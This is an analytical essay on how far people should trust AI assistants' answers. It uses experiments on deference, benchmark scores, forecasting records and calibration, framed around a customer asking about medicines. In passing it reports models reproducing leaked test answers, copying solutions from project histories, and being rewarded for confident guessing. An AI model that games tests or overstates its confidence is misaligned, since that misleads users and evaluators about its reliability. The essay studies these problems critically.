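The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because the wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway, and many participants who adopted one would have been wrong without any help. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm and is still serious. Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for those who worked alone, and their confidence didn't fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

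In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows how often people adopted the assistant's answer after opening the chat.

| Condition | Adopted right answers | Adopted wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 1.16 |
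| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 1.08 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.93 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 1.10 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.60 |

The ratio in the last column works like the one in Goldman's formula for a second expert. Suppose the odds that the assistant's answer about the tablets is right are 9 to 1, and a neighbour tells the customer, "I asked it the same thing, and its answer looked fine to me." If the neighbour is as undiscerning as the people in the first experiment, his approval should raise her odds only to 9 × 1.16, or about 10.4 to 1. Under time pressure it would tell her nothing useful. (The ratio below 1 doesn't show that hurried people prefer wrong answers, because the effect of time pressure on people's selectivity was not statistically significant.)

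Payment and feedback made people much more selective. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group that had neither. They also did better overall, but wrong advice lowered their scores by at least as many points as it lowered the other group's. They got 64% right on a puzzle without the assistant and 46% right when the assistant was set to be wrong, compared with 42% and 31% in the other group. This comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the assistant.

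The same people received both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped. Feedback seems likely to have mattered, because it let participants see the assistant make mistakes, as participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study had seen a model do. The customer seldom gets such feedback.

Stated trust predicted behaviour to some extent. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of adopting a wrong answer after opening the chat. People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to adopt one.

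Shaw and Nave didn't have a group that received the same answers from a person, so their results don't show whether people surrender to a model more readily than to a confident classmate. In experiments on human advice, people give the advice well below half the weight on average, which suggests that they might. But participants in those experiments gave an estimate before receiving any advice, so they already had an opinion to defend, whereas a person who opens a chat because she is stuck may have none.

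Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) offer an explanation for this kind of deference in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. A search engine returns several documents and the reader judges which to believe, whereas a model combines its material into one fluent answer. They argue that plausible wording then replaces evaluation, and the reader feels that she knows something without having judged it. The extra confidence of people with an assistant fits this account. But people began to evaluate the answers again when they had a reason to and could see the results, so the fluent wording didn't make evaluation impossible.

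### Advice from lawyers, doctors and models

Everyone can agree on the right answer to a puzzle, but few people use an assistant mainly for puzzles. Two groups of researchers compared models with professionals on legal and medical questions, but participants only said what they would do and did not have to act on the advice.

In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues showed people in Britain 18 short legal problems, half with advice from GPT-4o and half with advice from a lawyer. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice, on a nine-point scale. Among the 50 who didn't know who had written the advice, the model's averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. A second experiment with 78 people found a smaller difference in the same direction. Among another 50 people who knew who had written the advice,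 the averages were 7.42 and 7.30, and the difference was not statistically significant.

These ratings don't show whether participants preferred the better advice. In one case, a council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence. The model advised the owner to comply. The lawyer explained that an ordinary fence of any colour or material needs no planning permission if it meets the height rules, unless the property is somewhere like a conservation area. An owner who followed the model's advice might give up a fence he was entitled to build, and most readers would have no way of knowing this.

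In *Objection Overruled!*, a third group of 110 people did better than chance at telling the model's advice from the lawyers'. So people's preference for the model's writing doesn't depend on mistaking it for a lawyer's.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and had GPT-3, a model much weaker than today's, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the model's answers, and the researchers sorted them into a more accurate and a less accurate group. Then 96 people rated a mixture of doctors' replies and model answers from both groups, without knowing the source of each.

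Participants rated how likely they would be to follow the advice on a five-point scale, giving the model's more accurate answers 4.00, its less accurate answers 3.85 and the doctors' answers 3.68. None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants judged 95% of the more accurate answers valid, compared with 87% of the less accurate ones and 81% of the doctors'. The doctors had typed short replies, some with spelling mistakes, which participants found harder to understand. Participants may therefore have rated the model's answers higher because they were written more clearly.

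Participants in these blind comparisons couldn't judge the content and knew nothing about the speaker, so their low sensitivity to accuracy mainly shows how little a layperson can learn from the text alone.

### When people don't take good advice

In the largest of these studies, excessive deference wasn't people's main problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

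Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used models, and it chose the right action about as often. All three models are now old, but even they could provide far more information than their users got from them.

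Some of the loss happened because users left out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found such omissions in the user's first message in 16 of them. Sometimes the model's answers were at fault. Two users described the symptoms of a dangerous brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

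The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users then often left it out of their final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions in a conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. The odds that a condition was correct were therefore about 1.2 times as high for users' lists as for the models' suggestions, which is close to the factor of 1.16 in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The comparison is loose, because users could also list conditions that the model hadn't mentioned, but it suggests that both studies found people to be poor at selecting a model's correct suggestions. This looks like surrender when the model gives a single answer to a puzzle, whereas people choosing among several possible diagnoses drop correct suggestions along with wrong ones.

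Some users tried to judge the model as they would a person. One held back information and used it later to check the conditions the model suggested, as a customer might test a new pharmacist with a question she can already answer. Another explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Confidence is a reasonable cue with a human adviser who will lose people's trust if he is wrong, but the user had no particular reason to think it meant the same in a model.

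### Does it matter to people whether anyone can be blamed?

If people defer to human advisers partly because someone will answer for a mistake, they should defer less to a model when they learn that nobody will answer for its mistakes. None of the experiments described above told participants that no one was liable or that the source couldn't be blamed, so their evidence on this point is indirect.

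Most advice experiments can't show whether people consider an adviser's accountability, because the human adviser is an anonymous stranger. In the experiment by Logg and colleagues, the human advice came from earlier participants, whom nobody could have sued or shamed for a bad guess. The experiment does show that people give some weight to advisers with nothing at stake, and that they gave more to an algorithm that also had nothing at stake.

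Lawyers and doctors do have something at stake. In Schneiders and colleagues' study, lawyers scored 0.56 points higher among people who knew the source of the advice than among people who didn't, while the model scored only 0.19 points higher. The label "lawyer" may have made participants think of a lawyer's duty to her clients, but it may equally have made them think of her training. The statistical evidence that labels helped the lawyers more than the model is also weak.

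One of Shekar and colleagues' experiments comes closer to separating the two explanations. They told each of 100 people that all the answers they were about to see came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the real source. The labels made little difference to most ratings, but people trusted the model's more accurate answers more under the label "doctor" than under the other two. If participants had mainly wanted someone who could be held responsible, they should have trusted "doctor" and "doctor assisted by AI" about equally, because both include a licensed professional. The result therefore counts slightly against liability as the explanation for the doctor's advantage. But only about 33 people saw each label, and some may have suspected that the assisted doctor hadn't checked the answers.

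Wanting someone to blame could also explain why people prefer human advice when they have to act on it. For health plans, the American Marketing Association's summary instead attributes the preference to people seeing human advisers as more empathetic and trustworthy. A wish for someone to hold responsible could be part of what participants mean by "trustworthy", but a rating scale can't show whether it is.

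Ordinary people seem willing to blame machines. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the philosopher Markus Kneer asked people to judge deceptive statements by a human or a robot. They were willing to say that the robot intended to deceive and had lied, and they blamed it about as much as the human. Butlin and Viebahn are less willing to describe machines this way, and they could reply that blaming a robot on a questionnaire has no effect on it. Kneer's participants were also judging a robot in a story, so they didn't have to decide whether to believe it.

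Still, the result suggests how users could go wrong. If the customer thinks the assistant can lie and deserve blame, she may also assume that it has the pharmacist's reasons to be careful. She would then be trusting it because of a risk it doesn't face. These experiments didn't measure whether people who blame machines more readily also follow them more readily.

In a direct test, everyone would get the same answers from the same assistant, with the same description of how good it is. The test would vary only what people are told happens after a mistake. One group might be told that the provider pays for any harm, and another that nobody does. Some of the answers would have to be wrong. If the promise of payment led people to follow right and wrong answers more often by the same proportion, it would have made them more trusting but no better at deciding when to trust.

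## Can a record of past accuracy replace a speaker's reputation?

A source can be reliable even if it has nothing to lose by being wrong, and its track record can show whether it is. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice can have about an expert, though they are often hard to get. A model's record is easy to compile, because someone can ask it 300 questions about pairs of medicines in an evening, compare the answers with a reference work, and publish the score. The pharmacist's customers know that he has a licence and that the neighbours like him, but nobody has tested him this way.

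Reputation can also be a poor guide to accuracy. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* At least some of them must have been wrong, despite their reputations.

So perhaps the customer should ignore the fact that the assistant has no reputation to lose, and look up its score instead. To infer from the score that its next answer is probably right, she needs three things:

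- The same source. The model that took the test has to be the one that answers her.
- The same kind of question. Her question has to resemble the ones in the test.
- An independent check. Somebody has to establish the right answers without relying on the model, or on anything that shares its mistakes.

### What 300 correct answers prove

Suppose the checker finds no mistakes in 300 answers. The model may still get some questions of this kind wrong. If its error rate is p, the chance that it answers 300 in a row correctly is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.99% and less when p is larger. The checker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, meaning that a model with a higher error rate would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. When the checker finds no mistakes in a long test, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of answers.

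| Answers checked, all correct | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single mistake among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the tester drew the 300 questions at random from some pool, and the result applies only to that pool. If the pool is every pair of common medicines that a pharmacy sells, it includes the customer's two boxes of tablets, and she learns more about the assistant's reliability than she is ever likely to learn about the pharmacist's. She doesn't learn how reliable the assistant is about her herbal tea, which is outside the pool. Even if the pool included a few new medicines, perhaps only three of the 300 questions would concern them, and three correct answers are compatible with an error rate of 60% on questions about new medicines.

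She should also care more about some errors than others. If 270 of the 300 pairs were safe, a model that labeled every pair safe would get 270 right. Only the other 30 pairs test whether a model detects danger. If a model flagged all 30, the checker could conclude that it misses fewer than 9.5% of dangerous pairs, but not that it misses fewer than 1%.

The accuracy check itself can be wrong. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed code changes that an automatic grader had marked correct, and they would have rejected many of them. Similarly, an automatic grader of medical answers could pass a reply that matches the reference work's "yes" but leaves out an important exception.

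### A record of which model?

A pharmacist who did well last year is the same person this year, but AI providers replace their models too often for a record to build up slowly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a contest between AI systems and professional forecasters from 7 January to 15 April 2026. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), which analyzed the contest, appeared on 2 September. Metaculus had built some of the systems itself, with identical instructions, to compare models, and the best of these used GPT-5.1. Anyone who used the analysis to choose an assistant in September was relying on results for the previous winter's models.

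The medicines test is much quicker. A pharmacologist who spends ten minutes on each answer can check 300 in 50 hours, so a provider or a pharmacy chain could repeat the test for every new version. The chain could also refuse to switch to a new version until somebody has tested it. But a record of whether people who followed the advice came to harm would take more than a week to rebuild.

The software around a model also affects its score. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a set of 500 programming problems that many companies have used to compare models. In February 2026 Epoch AI improved the software through which models attempt these problems and gave the models more room to work. They then scored significantly higher. So testing a model in its provider's own app only partly tests the pharmacy chain's assistant, which may have different instructions and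 search different pages.

### Leaked questions and selected results

A high test score means less if the model saw the problems during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this happened with SWE-bench Verified, the test that Epoch AI describes. The problems come from public software projects, whose pages providers use as training text. OpenAI probed one of its own models, one of Anthropic's and one of Google's, and all three could reproduce the official solution or exact details of some problems. Google's model could do this when given only a problem's identification number.

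OpenAI first became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one, the grader accepted only code that used a setting called "edit_only", which the problem didn't require. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from the release notes of a later version of the software.

The test was also unfair to models. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that one of its older models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly graders that rejected correct solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro, on which leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped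 SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

It is easy to work out how much a leak can distort a score. If a model has memorised half of the answers and gets 80% of the other questions right, it scores

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%.

Its error rate on new questions is 20%, twice what the score suggests.

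A customer who asks about two common medicines needn't worry about the leak. If the model has memorised the leaflet that covers them, that helps her. The leak misleads her only if she takes the score as evidence about questions the model has never seen, such as the one about the herbal tea. To test how the model handles such questions, somebody would have to write new ones about medicines that came on the market after the provider collected its training text.

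Providers can also choose which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. To see what luck alone could do, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies that benefited.)

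This kind of selection undermines the 95% confidence in the medicines test. Suppose a provider has 27 versions, each with an error rate of 1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake. But if their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. If the provider publishes only the perfect score, the customer can't tell that it was the best of 27 attempts. To remedy this, Singh and colleagues propose publishing every result permanently, including those of private versions.

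Even a fair Arena score would be a poor substitute for the medicines test, because it records which answers people liked. People who voted for a reassuring reply about two medicines may not have known whether it was true.

### Does success at one task carry over to others?

A pharmacist who can explain how a blood thinner works can surely read a dosage label, because the same training taught him both. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people also expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

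Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this kind of generalisation. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimates for the other. For example, a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't make people think a model can add.

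When people did generalise, they could go badly wrong. People who saw a correct economics calculation became more confident about basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B, the model that had done the calculation, then got a sum wrong. It also correctly tracked football players' positions through a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identical problem.

Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models, all now old. GPT-4 ranked first if people used a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong, but last if they used it only when they were 99% sure it would be right. Its last place is weak evidence that people misjudge better models more, because GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model only 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1.

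The argument behind the estimate is more convincing. If one model could do only arithmetic, and another could also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler, single-variable kind, the second would be better. But a user who had seen it solve a multivariable problem would also give it single-variable ones and get wrong answers, whereas nobody would ask the first model to do calculus.

Later studies mostly agree. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than they predicted a model's. The paper also describes experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, whose participants assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for a model. This suggests that people would be especially put off when a model fails at an easy task. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues,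 2026) tested this with 577 Americans, who watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five mistakes. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

The average bid was 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. It made no significant difference whether the tool had failed on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants did respond to the record, but perhaps too little. If the error rate carried over to the new diagrams, the expected reward would fall from 45 cents to 25 as the mistakes rose from one to five, yet bids fell by only 6. (The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted that they could.)

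*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) says that inferring broad competence from success at a narrow task is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. The inference is usually sound for a pharmacist, because many human skills draw on the same general capacities. Someone testing a model has to define "the same kind of question" much more narrowly, and show separately that a good score on blood thinners carries over to herbal remedies. If questions about medicines fall into 20 kinds, checking 300 answers of each kind means checking 6,000, which would take a pharmacologist 1,000 hours. A large provider could easily pay for that, but the customer would still have to know which kind her question belongs to.

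### Forecasts that events settle

Forecasting contests avoid several of these problems. The answers can't leak, because nobody knows them when the forecasters submit their predictions, and the predictions can later be checked against what happened. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081.

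By July 2026 that gap had more or less closed. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute announced that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems' accuracy from the superforecasters'. The best system came from the company Cassi AI.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters made them mostly alone, although they do better in teams. The institute has to adjust the scores statistically to compare these forecasts with those on newer questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but the institute admits that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster's warning that "given enough evaluations, eventually one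 will fall under this mark by chance".

Metaculus uses new human forecasts in each contest, and its results are similar. In mid-2025 a team of the ten best AI systems finished 20 points per question behind a team of ten professionals. In summer 2026 the AI team was only 0.26 points behind, a difference that could easily be luck, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). However, four of the professionals individually beat every AI system.

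A forecaster can also earn a good record by using other people's knowledge. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar websites. For these, forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, which is roughly the crowd's estimate of the probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that anyone who repeated that price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none reliably beat it, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. Goldman's point about agreement applies here too. If a system repeats the market price, its record is good evidence for its forecasts, but its agreement with the market gives no further evidence to someone who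 has already seen the price.

A forecasting record also doesn't cover every kind of forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a certain party's victory would affect the stock market. Good human and AI forecasters have also kept underestimating progress in AI. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a handful of famous math problems, before the end of the year, but AI has since solved one.

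### Trials that count what happens to patients

In medicine, the closest thing to a forecasting contest is a trial that measures what happens to patients. A pharmacy chain could introduce the assistant in half of its shops, chosen at random, and count how many customers from each half were admitted to hospital because of their medicines. The hospital's records would provide an independent check, and the trial would test the assistant on the questions customers actually ask.

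A trial would also measure what people do with the answers. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the models did far better alone than the people who used them, so a published record of the models' own accuracy would have badly misled those users about their prospects. (That experiment used written scenarios, so it couldn't measure anyone's health.)

The main difficulty is that serious harm is rare. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one in 10,000, about 30,000 of the chain's customers would have to take the assistant's advice with no injuries.

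The customer already relies on trials to judge the tablets themselves. A tablet has no reputation and can't be sincere, but she has good reason to believe it works because researchers gave it to thousands of people and recorded the results. The manufacturer then has to keep making the same tablet, whereas an AI provider may replace its model before a trial of that model is over.

### What the customer can do with a score

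If someone has just tested the customer's version of the assistant on common medicines, published every result and checked the answers independently, she has excellent evidence for judging its answer about her two boxes of tablets. That is probably better evidence than the pharmacist's twenty years in the same shop, since many of his mistakes never came to light. But she has almost no such evidence for the herbal tea, so the pharmacist's habit of looking things up matters more there than the assistant's score.

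The score creates an incentive for the provider, which can advertise a good score, but not for the model, which has nothing at stake. The provider therefore has a reason to make answers more accurate on the subjects that testers ask about, but also to test 27 versions and publish one result.

A score also gives the user no standing to complain. If the assistant gets one question in a hundred wrong and hers is the one, nobody has broken a promise to her. The published error rate may even weaken her case, because the provider can say that it told her the risk. She has a better complaint if the provider invented the score or hid the bad ones, but that complaint is about what the provider said about its assistant, not what the assistant told her.

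## Can calibrated confidence replace a speaker's commitment?

A test score describes an assistant's answers in general, but the customer wants to know whether to trust the one on her screen. She can often judge a person's answer by how they say it. She would take the tablets home after hearing "Definitely", but wait after "I think so, but let me check." If the assistant could give a reliable confidence figure with each reply, such as 95% for her two medicines and 55% for the herbal tea, she would know when to ask the pharmacist. It might then matter less that the assistant can't commit itself to anything.

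### Calibrated but uninformative

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, is less useful than it sounds. Suppose three assistants answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions about medicines, and each gets 14 right.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 20 | 14 of 20 | Yes | 0.21 |
| B | 90% on ten, 50% on the other ten | 9 of 10, and 5 of 10 | Yes | 0.17 |
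| C | 95% on all 20 | 14 of 20 | No | 0.27 |

The last column gives the Brier score, the squared-error measure that ForecastBench uses (lower is better). When B assigns 90%, it scores 0.1² = 0.01 if it is right and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is wrong. Its average is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 10 × 0.25)/20 = 0.17. C scores worse than 0.25, which anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

A is perfectly calibrated, but its figure can't help the customer choose which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a similar example to separate calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A's figure is 70% whether its answer is right or wrong, so Goldman's ratio is 1 and the figure adds nothing to what the customer knew from A's overall record. B gives 90% for 9 of its 14 right answers and 1 of its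 6 wrong ones. The ratio for that figure is (9/14)/(1/6), or about 3.9, which raises the odds that the answer is right from 14:6 to 9:1.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a source's real chance of being right is p and it states q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the penalty for a source misstating its confidence, and it is zero only when q = p. The second is smaller for a source that can tell which answers are nearly certain. A source can therefore get a good Brier score by reporting its confidence honestly, by knowing a lot, or by some of both.

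### What a confident witness puts at risk

Confident advisers who prove wrong lose more trust than hesitant ones who do, and the same happens in court. Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues tested this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, reports that 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty. In half of the versions, the witness turned out to be wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief had left the room.

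Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one without the mistake, but less credible with it. A prosecution witness who had made the mistake but had admitted being unsure was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who had made none. In a second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident one until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they found the unconfident one more credible.

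MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from later experiments that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn how well a particular speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. Judging speakers this way takes some effort. According to *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a paper on preschoolers' trust, adults preferred a witness who had been unsure about her one mistake to a witness who was always sure. Adults who had to do another task at the same time chose the witness who was always sure, as five- and six-year-olds did.

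In the repeated game between the pharmacist and his customers, saying "Definitely" raises v, the amount he loses if he is wrong. This gives him a reason to save the word for answers he has checked, and his customers a reason to listen for it. Human confidence can be informative in practice too. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* cites research in which eyewitnesses' confidence predicted their accuracy fairly well under "pristine" conditions. But a model can say "definitely" about everything and lose nothing, so someone has to penalize it for confident errors if its confidence is to be informative.

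### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose to do this in the tests that developers use to compare models. The instructions for each question would name a confidence threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

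p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than 0 only when p is greater than t.

If t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its own formula gives 3.) If a model is 90% likely to be right, its expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should say that it doesn't know. At 75%, the expected score is the same either way.

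Most tests in effect set t at 0. A wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model can reliably answer 80 questions out of 100 and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 80 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 20 and 86 on average if it guesses, so the version that guesses ranks higher on a leaderboard. With t = 0.75, each wrong answer would lose three points, and guessing would lower the average score to 80 + 6 − 14 × 3 = 44.

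Students who face this kind of marking also guess, but they learn outside school that bluffing can be embarrassing. Kalai and colleagues think that models are always in the position of a student taking an exam. They asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They don't think that adding special tests for made-up answers will help much, because developers care more about the well-known tests, so they want confidence thresholds added to those.

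Anthropic's net score for Mythos 5.1, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, applies this rule with t = 0.5. That threshold would be far too low for the customer. If a false "yes" about her medicines is 99 times as bad as a true one is good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 99% confident. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but think this is impractical because the harm depends on the question and on who is asking. A pharmacist makes that adjustment automatically, taking more care over a blood thinner than over cough sweets.

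### Training a model to state its confidence

A threshold produces either an answer or a refusal. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to state its confidence as a percentage with each answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence. They subtracted the Brier penalty from that reward. A right answer at 90% confidence then scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% scores −0.01.

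Rewarding the confidence figure alone would be a mistake, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and saying 0%. The combined reward removes this temptation. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then being honest about it.

Damani and colleagues tried this on a small open model with 20,000 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the paragraphs the model needed, so it often had good reason to be unsure. They sorted the answers into bands by confidence and measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers in each band. The error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after theirs, while accuracy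 barely changed, at 63.0% and 62.1%. Telling the ordinarily trained model to think about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34.

The results were much weaker on six sets of questions unlike those in training. The calibration error was 0.40 before either kind of training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after the new training. The new training roughly halved the error, but if the remaining error is all overconfidence, answers given with 90% confidence would be right about 69% of the time. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is often high, and that the model may still be confident in several contradictory answers.

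### How well calibrated are recent models?

Calibration varies a lot from model to model. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. Some questions required careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others required recalling a particular word in a well-known book, or knowing something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

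Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. The worst model scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking one of the four options at random and saying 25%. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. But these scores reflect how much a model or person knows as well as how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so its percentages were not especially accurate, though underconfidence is a safer error than overconfidence.

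*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models and found that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. A user who knew this could read 98% as 82%. That would fix the calibration but not the discrimination, because the model put almost all of its answers between 90% and 100%, much as assistant C does in the table. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence levels more widely and was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident in the version of the test with buried evidence. Both companies have since released newer models, and models differ too much to assume that these behave the same way.

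### What reaches the hearer

Most assistants don't give a percentage for their confidence unless someone asks, so the customer has to judge it from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about a model's confidence fails to reach the reader. They recorded the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability it gave its chosen answer. Then they showed people the model's explanation without that number and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

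To compare the models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read their explanations, they took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counted how often the right one had received more confidence. Chance would give 50%. The figure was 75% to 78% for the models and only 59% to 60% for the people. So the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old) had information about their own reliability that their explanations mostly failed to convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

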